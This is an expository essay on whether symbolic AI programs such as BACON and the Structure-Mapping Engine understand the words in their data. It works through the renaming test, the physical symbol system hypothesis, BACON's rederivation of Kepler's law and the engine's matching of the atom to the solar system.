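# Whether a Program That Represents an "Atom" or a "Solar System" Understands Those Words

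## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Many artificial intelligence programs, especially those of the 1970s and 1980s, work on data that contains English words. A program that finds analogies may match a description of the solar system, containing words such as "sun", "planet" and "attracts", to a description of an atom. Philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether such a program understands these words. Some think it has something like the concepts of a planet and an atom, while others think it has only strings of letters, which the people who read its output interpret.

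Here is one line of such data, and below it the same line after somebody has replaced every word with an arbitrary string:

```
ATTRACTS(sun, planet)
G17(k4, k9)
```

A reader of English learns from the upper line that the sun pulls on a planet, but from the lower line only that some relation holds between two things, in that order. What does the upper line have that the lower one lacks, and does any of it make a difference to the program?

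Anyone with a copy of the program can find part of the answer by testing it. They can replace each word in the data with its own new string, using that string wherever the word appears, and run the program again. If the program only checks whether two items are the same or different, the new output will be the old output with the same replacements made. In notation, P(r(x)) = r(P(x)), where P is the program, x is its input and r is the replacement. The equation can fail if the program breaks ties alphabetically, because G17 may sort differently from the word it replaces, such as ATTRACTS. It can also fail if the program's code includes a rule for the string ATTRACTS and the string is not replaced there as well.

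This procedure is called the renaming test. Its other half is to check whether one's own opinion of the program changes. If the program behaves the same but no longer seems to have insight into physics, the impression of insight came from the words. The symbols may still have meant something, since a physicist who started writing "k4" for the sun would still know what the sun is. The test can show that a program does not use the spelling of its words, but not whether their meaning has some other source.

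### The terms

A *symbol* is an internal item that a program tells apart from other items and processes by rule, whatever anyone calls it. Similarly, a bottle cap can replace a lost bishop in chess, provided the players can tell it apart from the other pieces and move it diagonally. A *label* is a word of human language that people write on a symbol. The word SUGAR on a kitchen jar is a label, but the jar may hold salt. If a symbol labeled ATTRACTS is renamed G17, it no longer has a label but is still the same symbol.

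A *predicate* is a symbol for a property or a relation. In "Anna is taller than Ben", the predicate is "is taller than". It has two places to fill, and it matters who goes in which. ATTRACTS also has two places. In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) require little of the statements they give their analogy program. The program must be able to identify each statement's predicate, and there must be some way to identify the role of each argument (each item between the brackets). Neither condition concerns what the predicate means.

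A *representation* is an internal structure that a system uses to stand for something, much as a metro map stands for a railway when passengers plan a journey. One fact can have several representations, just as one railway can have several maps. Forbus and colleagues give the example of a red ball, which a program may encode as colour(ball) = red or as red(ball). The choice matters when a program compares the red ball with a blue one. In the first format, both descriptions contain "colour", which a matching program can line up, while red(ball) and blue(ball) have no predicate in common.

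The *content* of a representation is what it is about and how it describes that thing. A note on the fridge reading "no milk left" is about the milk and describes it as finished. If somebody then brings home two litres, the note has the same content but is now false. Ink marks that are about nothing cannot be false, so the possibility of error is a fair sign that something has content.

*Intentionality* is the philosopher's word for being about something, and it has no special connection with intending to do things. If a man ties a knot in his handkerchief to remind himself of the dentist, the knot is about the dentist only because he has decided that it is. A stranger would see only a knot. The knot has *derived intentionality*, which is aboutness that depends on an interpreter, and so do the words on a page. The man's memory of his appointment is the usual example of *original intentionality*,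 since it seems to be about the dentist without anyone having to interpret it.

Everyone can accept that ATTRACTS(sun, planet) is about the sun in the derived sense, because researchers wrote it in English for readers of English. People dispute whether a program's symbols would still be about anything without those readers.

### Three claims about one program

Someone who remarks that a program "saw that an atom is like a solar system" may be making any of these claims:

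- The program performs its task correctly. It pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons.
- The program's symbols are about the sun, the planets and atoms.
- The program understands atoms.

Aboutness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. A pocket calculator adds up a grocery bill correctly, but nothing in it is about groceries, because the same key presses would add up the ages of a football team. A wrong forecast of Tuesday's weather is still about Tuesday's weather. Aboutness is not sufficient for understanding either, since the sentences in a chemistry textbook are about atoms but the book does not understand anything.

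The claims also need different evidence. Checking performance means running the program and comparing its output with the right answer. Checking aboutness requires a theory of what makes one thing about another, and people with different theories can reach opposite verdicts on the same run of the program. Understanding has no agreed definition, but we expect a person who understands atoms to at least draw conclusions about them, recognise a description of an atom in unfamiliar wording, and notice when a sentence about atoms makes no sense. These abilities come in degrees, and success at one narrow task is weak evidence for them.

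Consciousness is a separate question. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) proposes reserving the word for experience, meaning how a mental state such as pain feels to whoever has it. He distinguishes experience from abilities such as discriminating and categorising stimuli, integrating information and accessing one's own internal states. William Rapaport's *A Role for Qualia* quotes this list and explains that these are the "easy" problems in Chalmers's scheme, the ones that a computational or neural account could in principle explain.

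Understanding, in the sense just given, belongs with those abilities rather than with experience. A dog can feel a toothache without understanding what causes it, and a program might conceivably have the abilities without having any experience. The claim that real understanding also requires experience would need a separate argument.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

For most of its early history AI was *symbolic*, meaning that researchers built programs that store and rearrange expressions like the one about the sun. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the boldest justification for this practice in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. Their physical symbol system hypothesis reads: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

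A physical symbol system is a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and arranges them into structures that Newell and Simon call expressions. For example, ATTRACTS(sun, planet) is an expression made of three symbols. The machine also contains processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Newell and Simon say that such a system strongly resembles every general-purpose computer, and even more closely resembles a machine defined by LISP, a programming language for manipulating symbols.

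By "necessary" Newell and Simon mean that any system with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they mean that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised further to make it generally intelligent. By general intelligence they mean intelligence with the scope of human action, so that in any real situation the system can behave in a way that suits its own ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. They compare the hypothesis to the cell doctrine in biology and plate tectonics in geology, which are short qualitative statements that set the terms for a whole science. They regard it as empirical and grant that it could be false.

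If the hypothesis is right, programs that manipulate expressions are the way to achieve general intelligence, and it becomes urgent to know what the symbols in those expressions mean and why. Newell and Simon stipulate that a symbol may designate any expression whatsoever, so nothing about the symbol itself, including its label, determines in advance what it designates. They trace this attitude to formal logic, which made its early progress by treating mathematics as a game with meaningless tokens and purely syntactic rules (rules that depend only on the shape and arrangement of the tokens).

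Newell and Simon replace the label with *designation*. In their definition, an expression designates a thing if the system can use the expression to act on the thing or to behave in ways that depend on it. This is easy to arrange inside a computer, where a program that stores a list under a name can use the name to fetch or change the list. The sun is a harder case. An analogy program cannot affect the sun, and its behaviour depends on the sun only through the researcher who knew some astronomy and typed the line. The definition does not settle whether such indirect dependence is enough, and much of the later argument concerns that question.

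Also, even if the hypothesis were true, it would only be about intelligent *action*, which Newell and Simon think people can recognise by its effects, in humans or in anything else. A machine that fully met their standard would have shown performance of the most general kind. Whether it also understood what it was doing would be a separate question, unless one thinks understanding is just performance of that breadth.

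### Two programs and a dispute

Two programs have served as the main examples. One is BACON, a program for scientific discovery that Pat Langley, Simon and others developed from the late 1970s. It searches tables of measurements for a formula that fits them, and in this way it arrived at Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to orbit.

The Structure-Mapping Engine, which Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner built in the 1980s, is a program for analogy. It takes two descriptions made of predicates, such as one of the solar system and one of Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, and looks for a way to pair their parts that preserves a connected system of relations.

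The complaint about words is older than both. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked the habit of naming parts of a program after what the programmer hopes they will do. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, the paper came out in April 1976, a month apart from the printed version of Newell and Simon's lecture. Drew McDermott was an AI researcher criticizing his own field. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", and the phrase is still in use. According to the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell borrowed it for one of the fallacies she identifies in present-day thinking about AI.

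In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argue that BACON and the Structure-Mapping Engine start from *hand-coded representations*, descriptions of a situation that the researchers have written themselves. The programs therefore skip *high-level perception*, the work of making sense of raw data at the level of concepts. In a passage copied into a student's course notes, *CCM*, they identify the physical symbol system hypothesis as the foundation of most traditional AI and object that its symbols are rigid, so the content of a representation can hardly change with the context.

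Morrison and Dietrich (1995) called the quarrel a "mistaken fight" in the subtitle of *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*. In 1998, Forbus and colleagues responded to criticisms of their program, arguing that most of the specific ones were incorrect and that "high-level perception" was an attractive metaphor too vague to serve as a technical proposal. They organised their response around five issues: how perception relates to analogy, where flexibility comes from, whether analogy works the same way in every domain, how researchers should use miniature test worlds, and how to judge whether a model is psychologically plausible. The list does not include what makes a symbol mean something. The two camps were mainly arguing about how to model human thought, and although the question about words also came up, they often did not answer it separately.

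Five views bear on that question. The first is that the words are only labels, and people supply any meaning they find in them. The second comes from Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, who demand that a program build its own representations from raw data, whereas BACON and the Structure-Mapping Engine receive theirs ready-made. The third is that a symbol's meaning lies in its *conceptual role*, the pattern of inferences that link it to other symbols. The fourth is that symbols need *grounding*, so a symbol for the sun must have a connection to the sun that does not depend on an outside interpreter. The fifth is that running a program can never be enough to make its symbols mean anything to the program itself. The philosopher John Searle defended this view with his Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

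## How BACON finds Kepler's law, and what its variable names do

BACON went through at least six versions, BACON.1 to BACON.6. Its makers named it after Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who wanted science to work upwards from collected observations.

BACON needs only a small table to find Kepler's third law. One column, D, gives each planet's average distance from the sun, and another, P, gives its period, the time it takes to orbit the sun. Kepler found that P is proportional to the 3/2 power of D, so D³/P² has the same value for every planet.

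### The derivation

Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, describe BACON.4 as a production system, meaning a program that consists of if-then rules. Most of its rules are heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing success. Three of them are enough for Kepler's law:

- If a term has the same value in every row, state that as a law.
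- If two terms rise together, form their ratio.
- If one term rises as the other falls, form their product.

A term is a column of the table. When the program forms a ratio or a product, it adds the result as a new column and treats it like the measured ones, so the rules can also be applied to the results they produce.

BACON.1, the first version, received data on three invented planets. The first three columns below are its input, and it computes the others from left to right.

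| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

Neither D nor P is constant, but they rise together, so the program forms D/P. This new term falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. That isn't constant either, but it rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two terms and gets D³/P². In row C this is 729/729, and in every row it is 1. The first rule now applies, and the program states the law.

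*Models of Scientific Discovery*, a critique by the historian of science Heeffer, quotes the BACON team's 1987 book as saying that these numbers "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". BACON.4 improved on this by using real figures for the six planets from Mercury to Saturn, with distances in multiples of the Earth's and periods in days. It found that D³/P² was about 7.50 millionths for every planet. It can ignore small amounts of noise, so the values don't have to match exactly.

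### The same run with x and y

If we rename the two measured columns x and y, and the planets k1, k2 and k3, BACON still forms x/y, then x²/y, then x³/y², and reports that the last of these is always 1. Its rules use only the numbers, which haven't changed. BACON therefore passes the renaming test on this problem, because only the names in its output change. The planet column only has to keep the rows apart. Simon and colleagues make a similar point when they remark that descriptions by colour, brightness and location could replace the planets' names.

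New names could affect the run if the program took its columns in alphabetical order. Suppose it began with y/x instead of x/y. The values would be 1, 2 and 3, which rise with x, so it would divide by x again to get y/x², with values 1, 0.5 and 0.333. These fall as y/x rises, so it would multiply the two to get y²/x³, which is 1 in every row. This is the same law in inverted form. Simon and colleagues report that the order in which BACON.4 tries pairs has only a second-order effect on its success.

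Changing a number, by contrast, affects the result. If somebody types 28 instead of 27 in the last row, D³/P² comes to about 0.93 there, and the law no longer fits every row.

The other half of the renaming test is to see whether renaming the variables changes our opinion of the program. We could describe the same run as rediscovering Kepler's third law, which sounds like a feat of astronomy, or as finding that x³/y² is 1 in three rows, which sounds like a decent piece of arithmetic.

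### The properties BACON adds, and who names them

BACON.4 cannot compute ratios or products from a column of names, such as those of chemical elements or particular batteries. Simon and colleagues call such a column a nominal variable. For each name, BACON.4 invents a number, which they call an intrinsic property, and stores it with the name.

The simplest example has five blocks, A to E. An experimenter connects two of them with a spring, stretches it, lets go and measures how fast each block accelerates. The ratio of the two accelerations is constant for each pair. With A as the first block, the ratios for B, C, D and E are 1.20, 0.80, 1.60 and 1.80, and the program stores these as properties of the four blocks. Then B takes the first place. The ratios for C, D and E are now 0.667, 1.33 and 1.50, and each is 0.833 times the number stored for that block. Multiplying 0.833 by B's stored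 number gives 1. The program has found that the ratio of accelerations equals the second block's number divided by the first block's number. A physicist will recognise the numbers as masses and the equation as the conservation of momentum.

In this example, BACON.4 relies on whether two names are the same, but not on what the names are. The program stored 1.20 for B when B was the second block, and it has to find that number again when B is the first, so the researchers tell it that the same objects can appear in either place. If they rename B as k7 throughout, nothing changes, but if they rename it in only one column, the program treats it as a new block and has no stored number for it.

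BACON.4 arrived at atomic weights by the same method, with an added rule that checks whether a set of values are all multiples of one number. In Simon and colleagues' illustrative figures, a standard volume of nitrous oxide contains 0.715 units of oxygen by weight, and the same volume of sulphur dioxide or carbon dioxide contains 1.430, exactly twice as much. The program stores the common divisor as a property of the element. The divisors for hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen are 0.0446, 0.715 and 0.625. The program then looks for a common divisor among these values and finds that oxygen's is 16 times hydrogen's and nitrogen's is 14 times hydrogen's.

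Simon and colleagues, rather than BACON, identify these numbers as atomic weights: "The reader may recognize these latter numbers as the atomic weights". People named the other properties too. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, write that the program attaches a number to each battery "which we would call the voltage". The number it attaches to each liquid in a mixing experiment is what the chemist Joseph Black called specific heat. Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984), in *The Search for Regularity*, write p for the property in their chemical example. They also discuss GLAUBER, a sister program that sorts substances into classes such as acids and alkalis. They note that although a chemist can see hydrogen and chlorine in the formula HCl, the formulas are "simply arbitrary labels" for GLAUBER.

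People also interpret whole equations. When BACON.6 worked on a gas whose temperature T was in degrees Celsius, it found parameters that Langley and colleagues rearrange into PV = 8.32N(T − 273), where P here is the pressure, V the volume and N the quantity of gas. They write that the program has "effectively introduced the Kelvin scale", which starts at absolute zero, about 273 degrees below zero Celsius. The program found the 273 without being given it, because the fit required it, but the researchers interpreted it as a temperature scale.

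BACON still achieved something real, because the column of masses or specific heats was not in its input, and it used that column to find further laws. Bradshaw and colleagues say that BACON "invents the concept" of specific heat. Simon and colleagues had been more careful about atoms. BACON.4 finds that water contains two "quanta" of hydrogen and one of oxygen, and that the oxygen quantum weighs sixteen times as much as a hydrogen quantum. They say that this is not a discovery of the atomic theory, although they find it hard to specify what is missing. They suggest that perhaps a system has an atomic theory only if it has an internal representation for atoms, each with its weight and other properties, uses sets of atoms to represent molecules, and has operations that rearrange those sets as chemical reactions do. These requirements concern what the program can do with its symbols, so printing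 the word "atom" beside the number 16 would not bring BACON any closer to meeting them.

### When the program uses the type of a variable

So far, it has mattered only whether two names are the same. Some later versions need a little more. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) says that version can "ignore differences between similar concepts". A program might judge similarity by comparing numbers, in which case the names play no part in the judgment, or by using a type that the programmer has assigned.

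BACON.5 is a clearer case. When two objects have the same set of properties with different values, it assumes that the law will treat the two objects symmetrically. Take Black's law, which gives the final temperature f of two liquids after mixing:

c₁m₁t₁ + c₂m₂t₂ = (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂)f

Here m is each liquid's mass, t its starting temperature and c its specific heat. Once the program has found how the first liquid's mass and temperature enter the law, it tries the same form for the second liquid and checks it against the data. To reuse the form, it must have some record that m₁ and m₂ are the same kind of quantity.

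Replacing "mass" with G3 for both liquids would preserve this record, but giving the two masses unrelated names might destroy it, if the program stores it in the names. Even then, the program would still find Black's law, but more slowly, because Bradshaw and colleagues report that other versions found it without the assumption, "more tediously".

The researchers also sketch a version that they had not yet built. They would tell it that heat and heat capacity are extensive quantities, meaning that the amounts add up when two bodies are combined, and that mixing conserves them. The form of the law then follows almost at once, and the data are needed only to find the specific heats. In such a program the tag "extensive" would affect the reasoning by triggering a rule about adding. Its spelling still wouldn't matter, provided that any renaming covered the rule as well as the data.

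### Fourteen people without labels

Like BACON, some people can find Kepler's law without being told that the data describe planets. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 people data equivalent to Kepler's and asked them to find a law that summarised the numbers. Nobody told them where the data came from, and the variables had no meaningful names. Four of the 14 found that one quantity varies as the 3/2 power of the other, and a fifth came very close.

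Qin and Simon tape-recorded the attempts. The subjects spent most of their effort trying out possible functions, using heuristics similar to BACON's, and the records of those who succeeded show no "creative" process beyond ordinary problem solving. Qin and Simon conclude that people intelligent enough to do well at a good university can rediscover the law under conditions rather like Kepler's.

The result supports BACON's defenders in one respect. The four people who found the formula could not consider what the columns meant, so finding it does not require thinking about planets. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss the program's search because it ignores what the columns mean.

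At the end of the experiment, those four people could have said that the second column grows as the 3/2 power of the first, but they could not have said anything about orbits. It seems right to say that they found the formula in Kepler's law, but odd to say that they found out how planets move. The sentence "BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law" conflates these two discoveries, and the experiment is good evidence that someone can make the first without the second.

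The four people still differ from the program because they can use the information that the columns were distances and periods, and BACON, with its three rules, cannot. Once told this, they can work out that a planet four times as far from the sun as the Earth would have a year eight times as long. They can also ask why the law holds, or whether it applies to moons. They already had the concept of a planet and lacked only the information that it was relevant.

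The experiment also does not show that labels would make no difference to people. Testing that would require a second group given the same numbers with the proper headings. Knowing the subject might help people by suggesting that there is a law worth looking for, but it might also hinder them, as Kepler's own career suggests.

### Who chose the columns?

Chalmers and colleagues object that Kepler had many kinds of data to choose from and many ways of interpreting them, whereas BACON receives the data that matter in a neat table. Someone who already knows the law knows which data to put in that table, and Chalmers and colleagues think BACON's makers relied on this hindsight without realising it.

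The history fits this objection. According to Heeffer, Kepler came to believe in 1595 that the planets' distances follow from nesting the five regular solids, and in 1599 he tried to calculate the distances from musical ratios. He wrote that his third law came to him on 8 March 1618, that he rejected it after a faulty calculation, and that he returned to it on 15 May, after seventeen years of work on Tycho Brahe's observations. Four of Qin and Simon's 14 subjects found the pattern in two columns of data in a laboratory, so it is difficult to see why Kepler needed so long if that had been the hard part.

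Heeffer goes further and concludes that induction from data does not fit Kepler's discovery at all. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion because, as Heeffer also points out, Kepler never explained how he found the law. Bradshaw and colleagues overstate the opposite case when they call the discovery "pure Baconian induction". They are right that no theory of the time determined the form of the law, but Kepler had many expectations about harmony and proportion, which may well have guided him.

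Even the column of distances depends on a theory. An astronomer on Earth sees points of light at various angles, and has to assume that the planets circle the sun before she can calculate each one's distance from it. BACON.3 received angles instead of periods, but they were angles between a planet and a fixed star as seen from the sun. Heeffer found no such table in the book where Kepler published the law.

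Heeffer has a stronger example in the law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it passes from air into water. The law relates the sines of two angles, and the BACON team gave BACON.4 the sines. For centuries, though, scholars had used Ptolemy's tables, which listed the angles themselves. In his table for light entering water, the angle of refraction grows by 7.5 degrees at one step, then 7, then 6.5, and keeps growing by half a degree less each time. These figures fit a quadratic formula perfectly, so a program that fitted curves to them would have found the wrong law.

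Kepler worked from Witelo's medieval version of these tables, noticed that the numbers were too regular, and concluded that Witelo had adjusted his measurements to make them orderly. BACON can allow for noise, but none of its heuristics would lead it to suspect that someone had altered the data. That suspicion requires knowing that the numbers are supposed to be measurements of light and that people sometimes alter their measurements, so knowing what the table was about changed what Kepler did with it.

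Heeffer has another complaint, that the team wrote the program's rules with the answer in mind. He points out that BACON.1's three planets also fit

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10

and asks why the program didn't find this "simpler" relation. The example is weaker than it looks. A quadratic has three adjustable coefficients, so one can pass it through any three points with different values of D. A fourth planet at distance 16 would settle the matter, because Kepler's law gives it a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69. Still, the suspicion has some basis. Bradshaw and colleagues say that they debugged the early versions mainly on Kepler's, Ohm's and Snell's laws (Snell's is the law of refraction). They add that they did not have Black's law in mind when they first built the program, and later versions found it anyway. The rules are therefore not a disguised copy of one law, although they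 do suit a science in which many laws are products and ratios.

### What the BACON team claimed

The program's makers conceded much of this in print, some of it before the critics wrote. Langley and colleagues say that the programmer provides the relevant variables and that the program merely prints its laws on a terminal screen. In BACON.6 the user also specifies which forms of equation to consider. Simon and colleagues say that BACON.4 does not make observations, design experiments or invent instruments, and that it has discovered nothing new to science. Until such a program makes a new discovery, they admit, anyone may claim that its programmers gave it the necessary knowledge implicitly. They know of no formal procedure for judging that claim, so one can only look through the program for assumptions made to suit a particular case. They judge BACON "reasonably free" of them. Heeffer quotes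 a guess from the 1987 book that inducing laws from data might take up between 1 and 10 per cent of a scientist's time.

Bradshaw and colleagues do claim sufficiency. They want to know whether the program's processes are enough to get from the data a discoverer used to the law he found. The underlying thesis is in the title of Simon's *The Scientist as Problem Solver*. If scientists are problem solvers, nobody needs a separate theory of discovery.

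Defenders can also reply to the charge that the data came ready-selected by citing Langley's report that BACON.3 could discover and ignore irrelevant variables. Such a program could presumably be given a column listing each planet's brightness and find that brightness doesn't matter. This answers part of the objection, but somebody still has to decide which columns to include, and the search grows quickly as columns are added, since two columns make one pair and twenty make 190.

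The objection doesn't refute the claim of sufficiency, which is about what can happen once the data are in place. But that claim gives much less support to Simon's broader thesis. Chalmers and colleagues are right that choosing what to measure was a large part of Kepler's problem. That choice may also be a kind of problem solving, but BACON doesn't make it and so provides no evidence that it is.

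The objection also changes how much the renaming test can tell us about BACON. Replacing "distance" and "period" with x and y has no effect on the run because the words' meanings mattered earlier, when the researchers chose what data to enter. They could choose these two quantities, out of everything one could record about a planet, because they knew what the words meant and which law they hoped to find.

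## How the Structure-Mapping Engine matches an atom to the solar system

BACON works on numbers, and the words in its input are mostly column headings. The Structure-Mapping Engine's input has no measurements, only words and brackets. The program can lose all its English words without any effect on its results, but swapping a single word for a synonym in the wrong place makes it miss part of the analogy.

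### Gentner's theory of analogy

The engine implements a theory of how people interpret analogies, which Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983), three years before the program existed. She begins by arguing that an analogy isn't better just because the two things have more in common. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, and they differ in size, but neither fact affects how good the analogy is. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

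In Gentner's view, an analogy carries over relations but not attributes. A relation is a predicate with two or more places, such as ATTRACTS(sun, planet), and an attribute is a predicate with one place, such as YELLOW(sun). Someone who hears that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system will conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. If they hear that a star system in the Andromeda galaxy is like ours, they may well conclude that its star is yellow. Gentner calls the comparison between star systems a literal similarity because attributes carry over as well as relations.

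She had some experimental support for this. When people interpreted comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" in writing, they wrote mostly about relations. They wrote less about relations when they described the objects separately. They also gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written the most about relations.

Not all relations carry over, however. The sun is more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass has a counterpart in the atom. According to Gentner, this is because mass belongs to a system of relations that depend on one another, and temperature does not. For example, if the sun attracted a planet less strongly, the planet would be further away, and if the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it.

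The theory therefore imposes these conditions on an analogy:

- *One-to-one correspondence*: each item in one description corresponds to at most one item in the other.
- *Parallel connectivity*: if two statements correspond, the items that fill the same places in them correspond too.
- *Systematicity*: people prefer an interpretation in which higher-order relations, which hold between whole statements, tie the matching relations together. CAUSE is an example of a higher-order relation.

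Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate the first two conditions with an example in which Fido the dog chased Fluffy the cat, and Fluffy likewise chased Squeaky. The two chases correspond, so Fido corresponds to Fluffy and Fluffy to Squeaky. Although Fluffy appears in both chases, she can't correspond to herself because she already has a counterpart.

Gentner illustrates systematicity with an analogy between heat escaping from a house and water in a vessel. A listener might know that the vessel has a lid on top and that puncturing the vessel causes the water to flow out. The analogy should carry over the fact about the puncture, which is more informative. Gentner could have used a rule that favours causal knowledge, but she chose one that favours deeply nested statements. Causal statements usually contain other statements, so this rule tends to favour them without referring to causes.

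She did this on purpose, because she wanted rules that depend only on the syntax of the descriptions and not on their subject. Otherwise, she argues, an analogy could never tell us anything new. We can understand "Man bites dog" even though we find it implausible, and we should likewise be able to work out what an analogy conveys before we decide whether to believe it.

### The two descriptions

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, print the descriptions of the solar system and the atom that they gave to the program. In a more compact notation, with line numbers standing for whole statements, they look like this:

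```
Solar system
s1  GREATER(MASS(sun), MASS(planet))
s2  ATTRACTS(sun, planet)
s3  REVOLVE-AROUND(planet, sun)
s4  CAUSE(AND(s1, s2), s3)
s5  GREATER(TEMPERATURE(sun), TEMPERATURE(planet))
s6  CAUSE(GRAVITY(MASS(sun), MASS(planet)), s2)

Atom
a1  GREATER(MASS(nucleus), MASS(electron))
a2  ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron)
a3  REVOLVE-AROUND(electron, nucleus)
a4  CAUSE(OPPOSITE-SIGN(CHARGE(nucleus), CHARGE(electron)), a2)
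```

Line s4 in the solar system's description represents the claim that the planet revolves around the sun because the sun is more massive and attracts it. The atom's description includes the fact that the electron revolves, but no reason for it.

MASS, TEMPERATURE and CHARGE are functions. A function picks out a thing or a quantity, as "the mass of the sun" does, and is neither true nor false. Whoever writes a description must declare whether each predicate is a function, an attribute or a relation, and whether it is commutative, meaning that the order of its arguments doesn't matter. The program uses these declarations and has no other information about the solar system or the atom. Falkenhainer and colleagues point out that even AND has no built-in logical meaning.

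### Pairing the parts

The program starts by listing every pair of items that might correspond, without checking whether the pairs are compatible. Falkenhainer and colleagues call these pairs match hypotheses. Under the rules for analogy, the program pairs two statements if they have the same predicate, unless that predicate is an attribute. It does the same for two functions with the same name. For each pair, it then matches arguments in corresponding places if both are objects or both are functions.

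Applying these rules by hand to the two descriptions gives 16 match hypotheses:

| In the solar system | In the atom | Reason for the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| difference in mass | difference in mass | both GREATER |
| difference in temperature | difference in mass | both GREATER |
| attraction | attraction | both ATTRACTS |
| revolving | revolving | both REVOLVE-AROUND |
| cause of the revolving | cause of the attraction | both CAUSE |
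| cause of the attraction | cause of the attraction | both CAUSE |
| mass of the sun or planet | mass of the nucleus or electron (4 pairs) | both MASS |
| temperature of the sun; of the planet | mass of the nucleus; of the electron (2 pairs) | same places in GREATER |
| sun or planet | nucleus or electron (4 pairs) | same place in another pair |

Many of these pairs conflict. For example, the sun is paired with both the nucleus and the electron. The program resolves these conflicts in the next step.

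### Filtering and merging

The program keeps a pair of statements only if their arguments can also be paired, so it discards both pairs of CAUSE statements. In the first pair, the cause of the revolving (s4) begins with AND and the cause of the atom's attraction (a4) begins with OPPOSITE-SIGN, which the program can't pair. In the second pair, which matches the two causes of attraction, GRAVITY can't be paired with OPPOSITE-SIGN. A physicist might regard this second pair as the closest parallel of all, since both statements explain an attraction by a property of the two bodies, but the program discards it because the properties have different names.

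For each remaining pair, the program determines which objects would have to correspond. If the two attractions are paired, for example, the sun must correspond to the nucleus and the planet to the electron. The program records which other pairs conflict with these correspondences, then combines compatible pairs into the largest possible sets, which Falkenhainer and colleagues call global mappings.

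The engine first joins pairs that belong to the same larger statement in the solar system. The difference in mass, the attraction and the revolving are all parts of s4, so it joins them. The difference in temperature is not part of any larger statement, so it remains on its own. It can't join the others afterwards, because the atom has only one statement with GREATER, and the difference in mass is already paired with that one.

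The result is three global mappings, with the scores that Falkenhainer and colleagues report:

| Mapping | Objects paired | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mapping: mass with mass, plus attraction and revolving | sun–nucleus, planet–electron | 6.03 |
| Temperature mapping: temperature with mass | sun–nucleus, planet–electron | 4.04 |
| Crossed mapping: the sun's mass with the electron's, the planet's with the nucleus's | sun–electron, planet–nucleus | 1.87 |

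The mass mapping is the usual reading of Rutherford's analogy. The program ranks it above the alternatives because the statement s4 connects its parts in the solar system, even though s4 has no counterpart in the atom.

The placement of the brackets therefore strongly affects the match. If the researchers had put the difference in temperature inside s4 and left the difference in mass outside, the same rules would have linked the revolving to temperature instead of mass. Falkenhainer and colleagues remark that temperature would have been the useful part of the comparison if the target had been a home heating system.

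### How the scores arise

Each pair receives a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much support it has. A pair of relations gets 0.5 for having the same predicate, 0.4 if their arguments could match, and 0.3 if they have the same depth of nesting. The program combines these numbers by multiplying the shortfalls from 1. For REVOLVE-AROUND this gives

1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.3) = 1 − 0.21 = 0.79.

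The pair then passes 80 per cent of its support down to its arguments, which add it in the same way to any support they have from elsewhere. This is how the program implements systematicity in its scores, since an object in a large matching structure receives support from every level above it. The score of a mapping is the sum of the support for all its pairs.

The crossed mapping is small enough to check by hand. Two functions score only 0.2 for having the same name and another 0.4 because their arguments could match, so each pair of masses scores 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52. Each pair of objects inside them receives 80 per cent of that score, or 0.416. The total for two pairs of masses and two pairs of objects is 2 × 0.52 + 2 × 0.416 = 1.872, which agrees with the published 1.87.

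The mass mapping scores about 2 points higher than the temperature mapping. By the same arithmetic, roughly 1.6 of those points come from the attraction and the revolving, which only the mass mapping includes. The rest come from pairing MASS with MASS instead of with TEMPERATURE. The support numbers don't follow from the theory, and Falkenhainer and colleagues had not systematically tested how sensitive the scores were to them, though in early trials the rankings did not seem very sensitive. They add that the numbers don't measure how probable any fact about the solar system is.

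### What the program infers

After it has found a mapping, the program can copy missing statements from the solar system to the atom, replacing each object with its counterpart. These copies are called candidate inferences. In the mass mapping, the statement about the cause of the revolving becomes

CAUSE(AND(GREATER(MASS(nucleus), MASS(electron)), ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron)), REVOLVE-AROUND(electron, nucleus)).

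The program's inference, put into English, is that the electron revolves around the nucleus because the nucleus is more massive and attracts it. This was not in the description of the atom, so the program has added something a reader can regard as an explanation.

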